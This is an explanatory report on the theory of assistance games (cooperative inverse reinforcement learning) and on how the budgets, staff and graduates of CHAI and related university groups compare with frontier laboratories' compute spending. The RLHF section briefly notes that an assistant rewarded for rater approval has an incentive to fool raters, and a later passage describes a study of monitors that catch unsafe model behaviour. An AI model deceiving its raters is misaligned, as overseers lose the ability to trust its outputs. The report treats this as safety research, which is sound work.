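# Academic research on assistance games and the spending of frontier AI laboratories

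## Assistance games and the two kinds of institution compared

An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine helps a person without fully knowing what the person wants. The two share one reward, a number that measures how well things go by the person's own standard, but only the person knows what determines it. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person says and does while it is already helping. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known version in 2016, proposing it as a definition of the problem of getting a machine to act on human values.

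Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually called frontier laboratories, train the most capable AI systems with budgets that no university group approaches. The standard method for turning a language model into an assistant does not treat the task as an assistance game. Most of the people who develop the theory of assistance games work outside the companies that build the systems it is meant for. How much this matters depends on what the theory requires and on what each kind of institution exists to produce.

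### The formal model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and a designer has to specify the reward beforehand. Designers often get it wrong. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it.

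*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in relying on inverse reinforcement learning alone. The first is that the robot may adopt the person's goal as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person values coffee, but it should not start pursuing coffee for its own use. Making the person's reward the robot's fixed objective easily solves this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is the assumption that the person performs the task efficiently, since efficient performance is poor teaching. Someone who wants the robot to take over making the coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what the steam button does. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves out these exchanges because it models the person as acting and the robot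 as only watching.

Their answer, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), makes both of them players. They write the game as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

where H stands for the human and R, as a superscript, for the robot. The right-hand column below applies each symbol to a small case: a user types "plot the sales figures" and has in mind either a chart by month (A) or a chart by region (B).

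| Symbol | Meaning | In the chart example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | The conversation so far and any chart on the screen |
| Aᴴ | The actions open to the person | Requests, answers, corrections |
| Aᴿ | The actions open to the machine | Draw A, draw B, or ask which |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How a message or a chart changes the conversation |
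| Θ | The possible values of θ, the hidden parameter that fixes what the person wants | {A, B} |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 10 for the right chart, −10 for the wrong one, −1 for a question |
| P₀ | The starting distribution over states and θ | An empty conversation; A with probability 0.7, B with 0.3 |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less | 1, since the exchange is short |

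The first state and θ are drawn from P₀ at the start of the game. The person sees θ, but the machine does not. Both know P₀, which the machine uses as its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to each goal before the person acts. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. T then gives the next state.

A solution is a pair of policies, that is, of rules for choosing actions. The person's policy πᴴ can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far. The machine's policy πᴿ can depend only on what has happened so far. The best pair maximises the expected total

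J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

and the expectation runs over θ as well, so a machine policy scores well only if it works across the goals that the person might have. As the person acts, the machine revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

A goal gains probability if it would have made the observed action likely. The update needs πᴴ, so the machine cannot learn anything from behaviour without a human model, which is an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a 2026 paper in which the human moves first at each step and the robot replies, concludes from this that what an action reveals depends on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal.

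A real user has not agreed on a policy with the machine in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the optimal pair of policies is the best the person and the machine could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, and that a working system would still face a coordination problem. Researchers who build assistants therefore tend to fix a model of the human first and then look for the machine's best response to it.

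An example from the 2016 paper shows why it matters that the person is a player too. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Taken alone, two staples are the better first move, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would then infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

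In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, where the mixed total of 51 is at least as good as 92 items of the favoured kind. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. The shared reward is enough to make teaching and learning worthwhile, even though neither player has an instruction to do either.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a formalisation of one class of assistance games, and "assistance game" has since become the usual name for the whole family. An earlier relative, the hidden-goal model that Fern and colleagues published in 2014, treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent the person teaching the assistant. In a newer model, from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the hidden parameter can change from round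 to round, as people's preferences do.

### When a question is worth asking

The chart example is small enough to solve by hand. If the machine guesses A, the expected reward is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

If it asks, hears the answer and draws the right chart, the reward is 10 − 1 = 9. The best policy asks.

Asking is not always better. If the likelier goal has probability p, guessing earns 20p − 10, which exceeds the 9 from asking once p is above 0.95. At the original 0.7, asking is worse than guessing if a question lowers the user's payoff by more than 6. An assistant that plays the game optimally asks when the stakes and its uncertainty are large compared with the nuisance of the question, and otherwise acts on the likelier goal.

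In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a language-model assistant around this comparison. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about the user's intent, simulates possible answers to a question, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for the effort of reading the question and writing the answer, exceeds the value of acting at once.

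They also drop the assumption, implicit in the arithmetic above, that the user can't correct a wrong chart. Suppose the user can reply "no, by region" and then get the right chart, which lowers the payoff by 2. Acting first now has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, slightly more than asking. In tests where simulated users could easily correct an answer, their program inferred that a question often added nothing. General-purpose reasoning agents adapted badly on the same kinds of task, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort went up. The simulated users were language models, each prompted with an intent, so the results are better evidence about the decision rule than about the patience of real people. Still, they give some reason to doubt that models will learn to judge when to ask just by reasoning for longer.

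### RLHF in the same terms

To build an assistant, a company first pretrains a model to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model behaves with users. Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example replies, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) described this sequence and its variants as the dominant way to train general AI assistants.

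In RLHF, raters compare candidates for the assistant's next reply in a conversation, and engineers train a separate reward model to predict which reply a rater would prefer. The engineers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Some raters are language models, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where they labelled pairs of replies for the preference data under nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators.

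RLHF learns a reward first and acts on it afterwards. Ratings provide evidence about what people want, the reward model condenses that evidence into one estimate, and the training step treats the estimate as the goal. A laboratory can repeat the cycle with fresh ratings, but the order within each cycle stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already analysed apprenticeship learning, which has a similar structure, as a special case of their game in which a learning phase is followed by a deployment phase where the robot acts alone. In an assistance game in general, the machine learns from the person while it is helping them. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which treats people as an outside source of feedback.

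Raters who score only the first reply can undervalue a clarifying question. In the chart example, they might compare chart A with the question "By month or by region?" A rater who reads the request as A gives the chart 10 and the question −1, because the question carries a penalty of 1 and has delivered nothing yet. A rater who reads the request as B gives the chart −10 and prefers the question. If raters divide as users do, seven in ten choose the chart, and the average scores are 4 for the chart and −1 for the question. Asking is worthwhile because the assistant's second reply earns a reward of 10, but no rater sees that reply.

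The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of such comparisons, sets the difference between two replies' scores to the logarithm of the odds of preference, here ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the chart. Training then pushes the assistant towards guessing, even though no rater has made a mistake, because raters judged only one reply and the benefit of asking a question comes in a later reply.

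In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that this is why language models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Their remedy was to let each annotator answer the clarifying question, see the resulting reply, and judge the whole exchange. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. In the chart example, the question would then satisfy all ten raters and the guess would satisfy seven. When trained on labels of this sort from simulated annotators, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 4 to 5% higher than with standard labels on a measure of how well their answers matched what different users expected.

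That result supports the diagnosis behind assistance games, that rating single replies hides the value of asking questions. But it also somewhat weakens the case for using them, because Zhang and colleagues repaired much of the fault within the ordinary RLHF pipeline by changing what the raters saw, without solving a game. A laboratory could apply the lesson without adopting the formalism.

The other complaint against RLHF is that raters can be fooled, and an assistant that earns reward from their approval has an incentive to fool them. This is harder to address by rating longer conversations. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ, so a machine gains nothing by merely looking successful. But someone or something must compute that reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which another language model reads a description of the task and judges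 whether the assistant completed it, so the protection is limited by the quality of the judge and the description.

### What each institution is paid to produce

The Berkeley researchers who wrote CIRL belong to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. CHAI was founded out of concern about what it calls the problem of control. Machines may come to surpass people across a wide range of objectives, people cannot predict the solutions these machines will find, and some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. The centre's stated goal is to turn AI research as a whole towards "provably beneficial systems", meaning systems backed by a mathematical argument that they will benefit people. According to Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*, Russell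 said at the launch that it would probably be a disaster for designers to specify a robot's values, and that robots should learn them from people instead.

*Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a profile by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, describes CHAI's "new model" of AI in three parts. The machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is, and human behaviour is evidence about it. These parts correspond to the shared reward, the prior and the belief update in the formal game.

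CHAI's funders pay for both research and the development of researchers. Open Philanthropy (2016), which made the largest launch grant, explained its grant by saying that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for people to enter. It described a later renewal as a way to expand research and student training. In the twelve months to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers and four of its students finished doctorates (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*). Some of the work listed in that report was on topics other than assistance games, including recommender systems, cooperation among several agents, the social effects of AI, and a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs. CHAI's spending on assistance games is therefore at most its whole budget, and probably much less.

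Researchers have taken the theory to other universities. Hadfield-Menell now runs a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Andrea Bajcsy, one of the graduates in Russell's report, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Groups like theirs operate as CHAI does, using grants to produce papers and train students. Some of the current work has no base at Berkeley. Nguyen-Hien and two of his three co-authors are at the National University of Singapore, and the third is at Oxford.

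A frontier laboratory sells access to its models, by subscription or by volume of use. It also raises money from investors, or in Google DeepMind's case from a parent company, on the expectation that the next model will be better. It spends most of its money on making models more capable, which includes computing power, salaries and data for research and training. This report calls that spending the capability budget. The laboratories also employ researchers who work on safety and publish papers, but a laboratory uses a method in a production model only if the method improves that model, and a proof about an idealised game does not do that on its own.

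Researchers move between the two kinds of institution. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of the 2016 paper, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Rohin Shah, lead author of a later paper on the benefits of assistance over reward learning, appeared on the podcast TalkRL as a research scientist at DeepMind. Michael Dennis, another of the 2023 graduates, also went to DeepMind. The theory is therefore known to some people in the laboratories, so ignorance is a weak explanation for any failure to use it.

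### Two separate questions

The fact that the universities have far less money does not show that their theory cannot matter, because the two claims need different evidence.

One question is how large the difference in research capacity is and how long it will last. Capacity here means money, people, computing power and access to the models themselves, because a group that can pay its staff but can't train or inspect a large model may still be unable to run some experiments. Grant records, staff lists and estimates of computing power can show how large the difference is now. Whether it lasts depends on growth rates and on how the two kinds of institution are funded. The pace gap is the difference between how fast assistance-game research advances and how fast frontier models do, and it could widen even if a university group doubled its output every few years.

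The other question is whether the theory needs equal capacity to affect frontier training. CHAI's leaders do not appear to think so. In a message that Founders Pledge published, they point to the "massive resources worldwide" behind the standard model of AI and conclude that CHAI has to get the wider research community to adopt and develop the new one. That is a plan to persuade the larger party, and it can work whatever the difference in budgets, because laboratories can read published theorems for free.

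Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game could be applied to a language model. It would take a large collection of tasks that people might want done, a user simulator (a program that plays the person through whole conversations), and a model to judge the results. A frontier laboratory could probably pay for all of these. If a laboratory would try the method on the basis of a theorem and a small experiment, the universities' lack of computing power is only a minor problem. If it would wait for a demonstration at something near frontier scale, that lack becomes the obstacle, because the demonstration itself requires frontier-scale resources. The hard part may instead be scientific. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to build an accurate human model, in which case a university with a frontier laboratory's budget might get no further than anyone else.

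## Grant records and staff lists of the university groups

CHAI's funders publish the size and length of their grants, and those records are the best public guide to its budget, though they show money promised rather than money spent. A university may spend a grant slowly or unevenly, so spending in any particular year could have been well above or below the grant's yearly average. It may also pay for part of a group's work from sources not listed on any funder's website.

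### Grants to CHAI since 2016

Most of the money on record came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its August 2016 grant to launch CHAI was $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy, Stuart Russell estimated that a fully funded CHAI could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and might eventually grow to about $7 million a year.

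In 2016 Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of this money was already allocated or soon would be. He had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy expected strong competition for that grant and set its own amount without waiting for the decision. It knew of no other funder that would consider giving the centre substantial money in the near future.

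Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The Open Philanthropy grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so CHAI could reach that level of spending only by finding about $0.9 million a year elsewhere or using up the grant early.

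In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. A larger renewal followed in January 2021, for $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

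Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, put the funder's total support at over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The three grants now total $17.7 million. If the earlier figure covered the same three, the 2021 grant was originally about $11.4 million, and the update added $0.5 million to $0.6 million.

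The same entry lists two smaller philanthropic funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds with over $120,000. By that count, Open Philanthropy had provided about 95% of the three funders' combined total. A centre with one dominant funder has to plan around that funder's priorities, and most of its grant income would be threatened if the funder decided not to renew.

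Open Philanthropy has funded CHAI's interns separately, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which collaborates with the centre and, according to CHAI, also employs Russell's assistant. One grant provided $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* reproduces what appears to be a later version of the same grant entry. The purpose, the two-year term and the reference to an earlier grant in February 2022 match, but the amount is $1,050,000, updated in May 2025.

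| Date | Purpose | Amount | Length | Average per year | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Launch of the centre | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | Graduate and postdoctoral research | $200,000 | 2 years | $0.10 million | Good Ventures |
| January 2021 | Research and student training | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.39 million | Good Ventures |
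| After February 2022 | Interns, through BERI | $1,050,000 (at first $500,000) | 2 years | $0.53 million | Longterm Wiki |
| Total to June 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Nearly $780,000 | Not given | – | EA Forum |
| Total to June 2022 | Effective Altruism Funds | Over $120,000 | Not given | – | EA Forum |

The 2021 renewal more than doubled the yearly average, but CHAI's main grant was still 34% of the $7 million that Russell had thought possible. Adding all of the enlarged internship grant brings the total to $2.9 million a year, or 42%. Russell's estimate was in 2016 dollars, so the shortfall is larger after adjusting for inflation. From August 2016 to January 2026, the three grants made directly to the university averaged about $1.9 million a year.

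The five-year 2021 grant ended around January 2026, and it is unclear what has funded the centre since then. CHAI may have unspent money from that grant, a newer grant, or other donors. It was still active in 2026, when it invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop, a four-day retreat on the Californian coast in June (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). Founders Pledge had earlier estimated that CHAI's in-person workshops cost about $1,000 per attendee, when the 2019 workshop had 85 attendees. At that rate, a workshop for 250 people would cost about $250,000, a tenth of the old grant's yearly average.

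A general shortage of philanthropic money is a poor explanation for the size of these grants, at least in recent years. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The difference between CHAI's $2.4 million a year and Russell's $7 million is less than 0.5% of that.

Other AI safety groups have also raised much more. Adam Gleave, a former doctoral student at CHAI, founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs programmes to build the field. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it obtained over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving among the main supporters. Open Philanthropy's three direct grants to CHAI totalled $17.7 million over almost ten years. The FAR.AI commitments may run for several years, so the yearly difference could be smaller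 than it looks.

Funders may have seen better uses for additional money than expanding CHAI, or CHAI may not have asked for much more, since a university centre can grow only as fast as its professors can take on students. The grant records fit either explanation.

### What the staff lists show

CHAI's leaders gave Founders Pledge a count of their people around 2020 or 2021. A September 2026 copy of the centre's people page allows a second count.

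| Group | About 2020–21 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty investigators | 9 | 10 |
| Affiliates | 18 | 30 |
| Doctoral students | Roughly 25 | 20 |
| Master's students | Not given | 1 |
| Postdocs and other research fellows | About 5 | 7 |
| Research scientists, engineers and associates | Not given | 6 |
| Staff | 5 | 3 |

The combined number of graduate students and research fellows went from about 30 to 28, so the larger grant of 2021 did not visibly enlarge the group of junior researchers. The grant may have replaced other income, covered rising costs or paid for a higher share of each student's time.

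The earlier count also shows that the grants were never CHAI's whole income. The two Open Philanthropy grants active in 2020 averaged $1.2 million a year, or about $35,000 for each of the 30 researchers and 5 staff. Grants also have to cover travel, computing and the university's overheads, so other money must have supported many of these people.

Some of the funding came through personal fellowships, which are awarded to students and do not appear in the centre's grants. Lauffer, who took his doctorate under Russell and a second Berkeley adviser, named a National Science Foundation fellowship as his source of funding in *About me*. Cassidy Laidlaw, lead author of *AssistanceZero*, held a fellowship from the US defence department's graduate programme, according to CHAI. Karim Abdel Sadek, who joined in 2025, has one from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation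 among AI systems and people. Federal agencies have therefore supported some of CHAI's researchers even when they gave the centre nothing directly.

The ten faculty members do not all work full-time for CHAI. Seven were among the eight people Open Philanthropy listed for the launch in 2016, and they run their own research groups at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. Many of the faculty work mainly on other subjects. Michael Wellman, for example, studies markets run by computer, and Emma Pierson, who joined later, works on inequality and healthcare. The 30 affiliates include philosophers, economists, a writer and a former judge of the California Supreme Court. The list of affiliates shows the range of disciplines CHAI is in contact with, but it is a poor measure of how much labour CHAI can direct.

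CHAI's page is also out of date in places. It still describes Tania Lombrozo's July 2018 move to Princeton and Hadfield-Menell's July 2021 start at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as upcoming. It lists Niklas Lauffer as a current doctoral student, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, a July 2026 interview, describes him as a recent graduate about to join Google DeepMind.

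Lauffer is probably not the only doctoral student on the page who has left. Ten of the 20 listed started in 2021 or earlier, seven of them in 2019 or 2020, and CHAI's alumni generally took four to seven years to finish. The number remaining is 19 if only Lauffer has left and 12 if those seven have left too. Either number would be higher if the page omits recent arrivals.

### The share that goes to assistance games

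Only three of the 21 graduate students' entries mention assistance games. Arnaud Fickinger wants to bring in social choice, the theory of how to combine several people's preferences. Laidlaw works on solving the games at larger scale. Mark Bedaywi lists them among several current interests, including inverse reinforcement learning and the game theory of persuasion. Fickinger started in 2019 and Laidlaw in 2020, so both are at or near the end of their studies.

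About seven others describe related work, such as human–AI collaboration or learning people's preferences. Some of it may use the formalism without naming it. The remaining students work on topics such as reinforcement learning theory, the internal workings of neural networks and programs that build models of the world.

These numbers give a rough estimate of CHAI's spending on the theory. If spending is proportional to the number of students, three out of 21 corresponds to about $0.3 million of the $2.4 million a year. Including the seven students working on neighbouring topics raises this to about $1.1 million, which is still less than half of the grant. The method is crude because the web page descriptions are short and may be years old, and a professor's time costs more than a student's.

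The call for posters for CHAI's 2026 workshop named 15 areas, and assistance games shared one of them with human–AI collaboration. The others included interpretability, AI governance, program synthesis and the formal verification of AI systems. CHAI's interns also worked on a wide range of topics. Andrew Garber's project was to extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to cases where the machine observes more of its surroundings than the person does. Other interns worked on an AI policy tracker, inference in Bayesian networks and training competing agents.

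Open Philanthropy's description of CHAI's launch grant listed topics as broad as the structure of human value systems and trade-offs among people. CHAI has never promised to work on only one formalism, and its funders did not ask it to.

### Where the doctoral students went

CHAI lists the positions of 15 former doctoral students in its alumni section and that of Scott Emmons, another of Russell's students, among its affiliates. Adding Lauffer and Andrea Bajcsy, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, brings the total to 18.

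| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | 4 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Frontier laboratories | 6 | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons, Niklas Lauffer (Google DeepMind); Olivia Watkins, Sam Toyer (OpenAI) |
| Nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave, Vael Gates (FAR.AI); Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety); Daniel Filan (MATS); Lawrence Chan (METR) |
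| Other companies | 3 | Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

MATS trains new AI safety researchers, and METR measures what AI models can do. Filan and Chan appear from their entries to have started working there before finishing their doctorates. Milli is in a Meta group that studies AI and society. If Meta is counted as a frontier laboratory, the laboratories' total is seven.

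A third of the 18 went to frontier laboratories, the most common destination, and half went to either universities or nonprofits. The pattern may be changing. Sadigh, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell, who left by 2020, became professors, while Watkins, Toyer and Lauffer, who finished in 2024 or later, chose frontier laboratories. These six people are too few to establish a trend, especially since CHAI does not keep the list current.

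Where graduates go affects the pace of university research. A graduate who becomes a professor recruits students and applies for grants, and can build a new research group. One who joins a laboratory gains access to frontier models, but the university loses a trained researcher and the laboratory decides what he or she works on. Most of the named laboratory posts are in safety or general research, and holding one is not evidence that the person still works on assistance games.

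Former postdocs and fellows have moved to both universities and frontier AI laboratories. Karthika Mohan became a professor at Oregon State University and Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California, while Alex Turner joined a Google DeepMind team that works on alignment.

Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2016 paper and one of CHAI's original investigators, has worked at a university and a frontier laboratory at the same time. FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan* lists her as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. CHAI's entry lists only the professorship. The FAR.AI profile is undated, so it does not show whether she still held the DeepMind post in the autumn of 2026.

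*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a Berkeley address for Laidlaw and lists the university as Dragan's affiliation too, which suggests that Laidlaw was still at Berkeley in the spring of that year. Researchers sometimes keep a university affiliation on a paper after they leave, so this is weaker evidence than a current staff list.

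Pay is an obvious reason to leave a university. Grant records do not give salaries, but they allow an estimate of the most CHAI could offer. If it had divided the entire 2021 grant among the 28 graduate students and research fellows in the later count, each would have received about $85,000 a year. Except for students who brought fellowships, the actual amount must have been lower, because the grant also had to cover other costs. A laboratory can pay its researchers from a far larger capability budget.

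Salary is probably only part of the reason former students join laboratories, and access to frontier models may matter as much. In his interview with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lauffer said he was especially excited to apply his safety research to systems that billions of people use. He planned to work on enforcing safety guarantees for language-model agents that act in the real world. A university could not offer him such a system even if it raised its pay.

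### MIT, Princeton, Stanford and the wider field

Three of CHAI's former students now lead university groups whose work is close to the theory of assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, who leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, wrote *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) with Rachel Ma and two others. The group's other papers from that year cover abusive deepfake videos, the risks of models that anyone can download, and ways to test whether language models reflect different cultures. Assistance games are one of several research topics in the group, as they are at Berkeley.

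Ma is a graduate student at MIT. She says she interned at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in the summer of 2025 and presented the assistance-game paper at an MIT event on AI alignment that September. The internship is a modest form of industry support, but it shows that university and company research are not sharply separated.

Fisac works at Princeton on the safety of robots around people. As a doctoral student, he helped solve the cooperative game without assuming that the two players had agreed on their policies in advance. He and his colleagues drew on cognitive science to model a person who acts to teach the robot, and a robot that takes this into account. CHAI reports that he planned to continue with models of human cognition at Princeton.

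Sadigh's group at Stanford develops algorithms for robots that adapt to people. She has received awards from the National Science Foundation, the US Air Force's research office, Google and Amazon. Such awards support a professor's research in general, so only part of the money could count towards assistance games even if all the amounts were known.

These groups all study other subjects too, so counting people gives a better idea of the effort on assistance games than adding up budgets. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of an online survey that sorts AI safety research by agenda, names five people for the area: Joar Skalse, Anca Dragan, Caspar Oesterheld, David Krueger and Stuart Russell. Such a list names well-known researchers and omits most of the students who do the work.

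Recent papers give a fuller count of researchers. *AssistanceZero* has eight authors, *Open-Universe Assistance Games* has four, and the study of clarifying questions by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues has four. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which the survey files under the same heading, has six. Dragan co-wrote two of these papers, so the total is 21 people. Adding Fickinger and Bedaywi brings it to 23.

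Few of the 23 are likely to work only on assistance games. Laidlaw, Dragan and Dylan Feng all contributed to *AssistanceZero*, but in their 2026 paper with Srivastava they tested programs that monitor a language model for unsafe behaviour, using kinds of failure absent from the programs' training data. Adding a detector for unusual conversations raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. The work is relevant to safety, but it does not involve a shared reward or a hidden goal.

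If the 23 people worked on assistance games for a quarter to half of their time, they would amount to 6 to 12 full-time researchers. Assuming each costs $100,000 to $200,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $0.6 million to $2.4 million a year. The true number of people is higher, because four papers and one staff list do not cover the whole field, and some robotics groups study the same problem under other names. Doubling the estimate to allow for the people missed would give at most about two dozen full-time researchers and $5 million a year.

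## Frontier laboratory spending and the compute universities can use

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much compute AI developers use. That is about 10,000 times the upper estimate of $5 million a year for all research on assistance games. But much of it pays for answering users' questions, which a university group does not have to do. Other published figures range from the construction spending of entire cloud businesses to the cost of a few training runs, so the ratio of laboratory spending to a university budget varies more than a thousandfold depending on the figure used.

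### Capital spending on data centres

The largest figures are the capital budgets of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an independent analyst's tally, adds up the four companies' guidance for 2026. The total was at least $640 billion in January, $720 billion to $745 billion in July, and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. A widely quoted figure of about $725 billion dates from the first-quarter results, so the plans have risen only slightly since the spring.

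Actual spending is close to the plans. Fitzgerald counted over $210 billion in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier.

Capital spending is what a company pays for buildings, chips and other equipment it will use for years. Most of this equipment is not used for frontier research. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI training.

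| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the world. Cloud customers and other AI products use the rest, and the developers' share also includes the chips that serve their users. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its frontier laboratory and everything else.

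OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which paid for it out of their capital budgets. Adding the laboratories' compute bills to those companies' capital spending would therefore count many of the same chips twice.

### OpenAI's compute costs

The most detailed figures for OpenAI are for 2024 and come from leaked financial documents that OpenAI gave investors in September of that year. The Information and The New York Times reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research compute figure, for a total of $5 billion on research and development (R&D). Had it assumed three years, the total would have been $6 billion. Because the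 documents predate the end of 2024, the figures for the last quarter are projections.

Denain and Wu (2026) used this estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to separate the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, from the work before it. In that earlier work, the company runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases.

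| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, artificial data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | About two-thirds |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | About a quarter |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |

The figure for final runs is the least certain of the three. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it, and Epoch AI did not know exactly how OpenAI trained that model, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is only a quarter of the R&D total, so the conclusion that experiments cost more than final runs does not depend on the exact assumptions.

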